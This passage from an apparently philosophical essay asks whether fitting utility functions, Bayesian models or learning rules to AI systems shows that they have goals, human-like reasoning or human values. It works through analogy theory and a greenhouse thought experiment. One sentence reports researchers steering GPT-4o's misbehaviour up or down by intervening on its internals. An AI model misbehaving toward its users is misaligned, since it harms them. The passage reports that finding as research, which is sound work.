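
More formalisms of the same kind would add little evidence. If utility theory, Bayes' rule and gradient descent each had these success rates and counted as independent evidence, together they would raise the probability only from 0.20 to 0.23. It would take 39 such formalisms to match one pass on the stricter test.

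A formalism is therefore evidence of a motive only to the extent that it would fit less often without the motive. We can construct a utility function like the twitching robot's for any policy, so both success rates are 100 percent and the probability stays at 0.20. Guest and Martin quote a similar complaint from 1988 by the psychologist Dominic Massaro, that a single neural-network model could reproduce results that imply mutually exclusive psychological processes. The blog post *Response to Ben Tappin and Stephen Gadsby* (2019) argues that researchers can adjust Bayesian models of belief to fit any data, so the useful question is what evidence should lower our confidence in them.

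The percentages in the table are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that the prior in a reverse inference depends on the task the person is doing. Success rates for AI systems could likewise differ between a video game and a conversation. Researchers would also need systems whose motives they already knew. They could train a hundred CoinRun agents with the coin in random places and a hundred with the coin always at the far right. After checking what each agent pursues, they could see how many in each group pass a proposed test for wanting the coin.

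### A spring and a circuit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes a distinction that the philosopher Mary Hesse drew in 1966. Two systems are formally analogous if the same formal theory applies to both, as when they obey the same equation. They are materially analogous if they share observable properties, as echoes and reflections do. Hesse held that a good analogical argument in science needs a material analogy and a causal relation between the known similarities and the feature we want to infer.

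A weight on a spring and a simple electrical circuit are formally analogous:

Weight: m × x″ + c × x′ + k × x = 0

Circuit: L × q″ + R × q′ + (1/C) × q = 0

In the first equation, x is the weight's distance from its resting point, x′ is its velocity and x″ its acceleration. The weight's mass is m, the friction is c and the stiffness of the spring is k. In the second equation, q is the charge on a capacitor, and q′ and q″ are its first and second rates of change. L is the circuit's inductance, R its resistance and C its capacitance.

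A 1-kilogram mass on a spring with a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre takes 0.63 seconds to bounce up and down once if friction is negligible. The charge in a circuit with an inductance of 1 henry and a capacitance of 0.01 farads also takes 0.63 seconds to complete a cycle if resistance is negligible. The same equation describes both systems. Quadrupling the mass doubles the time, so we can correctly infer that quadrupling the inductance would double it too. But the mass would also injure someone it fell on, and the equation gives us no reason to think that the charge would.

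The philosopher Paul Bartha has proposed two conditions that explain the difference. First, in the system we know about, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature we want to infer. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the other system, with no critical difference between the two systems. The inference about timing meets both conditions, because the equation connects the time to the mass and stiffness, and the circuit has quantities that play the same roles. The broken toe depends on the weight being a solid object, which isn't part of the equation.

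When we reason about an AI system's motives by analogy, we start from people, whose motives we know about. A hungry woman's choices among restaurants may fit a utility function, but her hunger comes from her body's need for food. An AI system that fits the same function has no such need, so the analogy fails for motives.

Formal analogies have had some striking successes in physics. The philosopher Mark Steiner argued that Erwin Schrödinger and others arrived at new equations through mathematical similarities with no known physical basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both Hesse and Bartha deny that a purely formal analogy can make a physical hypothesis plausible. However, in a more recent case that supports Steiner, physicists used formal analogies to develop methods for both classical statistical mechanics and quantum field theory, although the two differ greatly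 in their physics. These examples are good evidence that a formal analogy can lead to useful equations and methods. Researchers rely on a formal analogy in this way when they use utility theory to predict an AI system's choices, but a claim about motives concerns what produces those choices.

The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule separates good analogies from bad ones, because each depends on facts about its subject. Guest and Martin use his example of melting points. We can generalise from the melting point of one sample of a chemical element to every other sample, because an element is uniform, but we can't do this with wax, because its composition varies. Bartha (2020) agrees with Norton that analogical reasoning has no universal formal schema. Inferring shared motives or reasoning from a shared formalism therefore requires different extra premises, known as auxiliary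 assumptions, for each formalism.

### From a fitted utility to a goal

Imagine an AI system that controls the heating and watering in a greenhouse. An argument that it has the goal of keeping the plants alive could go as follows:

1. A utility function fits the system's choices when the only outcomes we allow are how many plants survive and how much the energy costs.
2. We know what kinds of mistakes the system makes, so we haven't confused its mistakes with its priorities.
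3. The same function predicts its choices in new situations, including ones where it has to use different means.
4. An internal state that represents the plants' survival helps to cause those choices.
5. So the system has the goal of keeping the plants alive.

Restricting the outcomes means that a utility function can fail to fit the system's choices, as long as we fix the list of outcomes before looking at those choices. Suppose the system spends $50 to save ten plants on Monday, but refuses to spend $40 to save ten plants of the same kind on Tuesday. No utility function that treats money spent as a cost fits both choices.

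Mistakes are harder to deal with. If the seedlings die in August, the system may care little about seedlings, or it may underestimate how fast soil dries in the heat. If engineers give it accurate moisture readings and it then waters the seedlings enough, its earlier failure was probably a mistake.

To test whether the function holds across situations, the engineers could disable the cooling and see whether the system orders shade cloth instead. In comparable tests of language models, utilities fitted to the models' answers have rarely predicted how well the models work toward an outcome.

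To test the causal premise, researchers need to intervene on the system's internal activity, as Wang and others did to increase or reduce GPT-4o's misbehaviour. Their result is much better evidence of a cause than a correlation, but the feature they altered may represent a type of character rather than an outcome the model is trying to bring about.

An intervention could distinguish a goal from a simpler cause of behaviour. Suppose the engineers strengthen the state that seems to represent the plants' survival. If that state is part of a goal, the system should turn up the heating on a cold night and the cooling on a hot afternoon. If it turns up the heating in both cases, the engineers have only found something that controls the heating. They should also make equally large changes to unrelated internal activity, because any large change might disrupt the system and change its behaviour.

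If all four premises are true, they establish that the system has a goal, but not how it reasons or whether its goal resembles a human one. To test for a resemblance, researchers would have to give gardeners and the system the same choices, including some where likely motives lead to different decisions. A gardener who loves her plants and a system whose goal is to have many living plants would both water them during a drought. If each could replace fifty old orchids with a thousand weeds, the system might accept and the gardener would probably refuse.

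They would also have to find out whether the goal is final or instrumental. If the system let the plants die after the owner stopped selling them, keeping them alive was probably only a means to something else, such as sales.

### From Bayesian answers to similar reasoning

An argument that starts from Bayes' rule leads to a conclusion about reasoning instead of goals:

1. A person and an AI system both revise their answers roughly as Bayes' rule requires.
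2. They start with similar priors.
3. They consider similar hypotheses, and agree on how likely the evidence is under each one.
4. They use similar procedures to get from the evidence to an answer.
5. So they reason in similar ways about these questions.

The first three premises support only the conclusion that the person and the system will give similar answers. The premise about procedures is also needed, because a population of bacteria can follow Bayes' rule without reasoning.

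Researchers can estimate priors by asking a learner for predictions before providing any evidence. They can find out which hypotheses the learner considers by giving examples that fit more than one rule. After the numbers 2, 4 and 8, a learner who thinks of doubling will expect 16, while one who thinks of adding 2, then 4, then 6 will expect 14.

In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) describe an experiment of this kind on neural networks. Kharitonov and Chaabouni trained several network designs on a small dataset that fitted both a rule based on hierarchical structure and a rule based on linear order. Transformers apparently learned the hierarchical rule, as did LSTMs with attention, a mechanism that lets a network give more weight to some parts of its input. LSTMs without attention learned the linear rule, as did convolutional networks, a design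 common in image recognition. All the networks were trained on the same data, so the difference came from their own biases.

Kodner and colleagues argue that learning from a feasible amount of data requires a restricted set of hypotheses. Children hear at most about ten million tokens a year, so a child would need at least 30,000 years to hear the 300 billion tokens used to train GPT-3. Kodner and colleagues conclude that children consider only some of the grammars that fit what they hear. They are defending a disputed theory of language, and their argument doesn't show which hypotheses a language model considers. But the difference in data is so large that we can't assume a child and a model started with similar hypotheses just because both became fluent.

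Researchers can compare procedures by looking at error patterns and at how much longer hard problems take than easy ones. They can also intervene. For example, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) proposes that altering a language model's internal activity can change its prior for a concept, while examples in the prompt add evidence.

If the alteration changes a model's prior, it should multiply the odds of a concept by the same amount however many examples the model has seen. Suppose the odds start at 1 to 4, each example multiplies them by 6, and the alteration multiplies them by 3. With no examples, the alteration raises the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4. After two examples, it raises them from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1. The paper reports that an account of this kind predicted the models' behaviour well, which suggests that something inside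 them works like a prior. To show that people reason in the same way, researchers would need comparable evidence about the brain.

### From a learning rule to shared values

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to make an argument from analogy logically valid, which Todd Davies and Stuart Russell proposed in 1987. We add a premise that certain factors determine the feature we want to infer. For example, if a used car's value depends only on its year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history, two cars that match on all six must have the same value. For learning, the argument might be:

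1. A person and an AI system learn by similar rules.
2. They receive similar rewards.
3. They learn from similar data.
4. The brain and the network have similar architectures.
5. They start from similar states.
6. Learners that are similar in these five respects come to value similar things.
7. People value certain things.
8. So the AI system values similar things.

This argument concludes that the system's goals resemble human ones. It is valid, but the premise that these five similarities are enough may be as hard to establish as the conclusion. That premise is also stronger than the one about cars, which applies only to exact matches. A person and an AI system would at best be roughly similar, so the premise holds only if small differences between learners have small effects. That isn't always true, since changing the random seed was enough to give some maze agents different preferences.

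The premises about similarity are also doubtful for current language models:

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Unsettled, but probably not standard backpropagation | Backpropagation with gradient descent |
| Rewards | Partly inborn, such as the taste of sugar | Human ratings and automatic checks |
| Data | Experience with a body and other people, including speech | Mostly text, in far larger amounts |
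| Architecture | Neurons that fire in spikes, with signals in both directions | Artificial neurons without spikes, with signals mostly going forward |
| Starting point | A brain that evolution has shaped | Mostly random weights |

*Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) traces the differences in architecture and learning rule to engineers' preference for whatever works. In 1998, O'Reilly listed six principles for biologically inspired networks. Artificial networks at the time met only two of them, spreading each representation over many units and learning from errors. Fishman and Hancox-Li judge that networks have not come much closer since. Transformers came out of work on machine translation and had no biological inspiration.

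Fishman and Hancox-Li accept that engineers could make artificial networks more like brains. They also note that transformers now work on images and protein structures as well as text. There is little reason to expect a network that predicts protein shapes to share a chatbot's values, even if their designs are similar.

Some of the differences in the table may not matter. To find out which do, researchers could train many networks, changing one factor at a time, and test what each network pursues. For example, they could reward the networks in one group for another agent's success and those in a second group only for their own. Interventions like those in the greenhouse would help show whether the first group had come to value the other agent's success or just had a habit of helping. Nobody could run the equivalent experiment on children, so the comparison with people would have to rely on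 natural differences in their drives and upbringing.

Someone might drop most of these premises and argue that learning from human text is enough to give a language model human-like values. That argument fits what happens when developers change the text, but it doesn't require humans and models to have similar learning rules. Researchers could test it by training two models on the same text with different learning rules. If both acquired the same human-like values, the text would be a better explanation than either rule.
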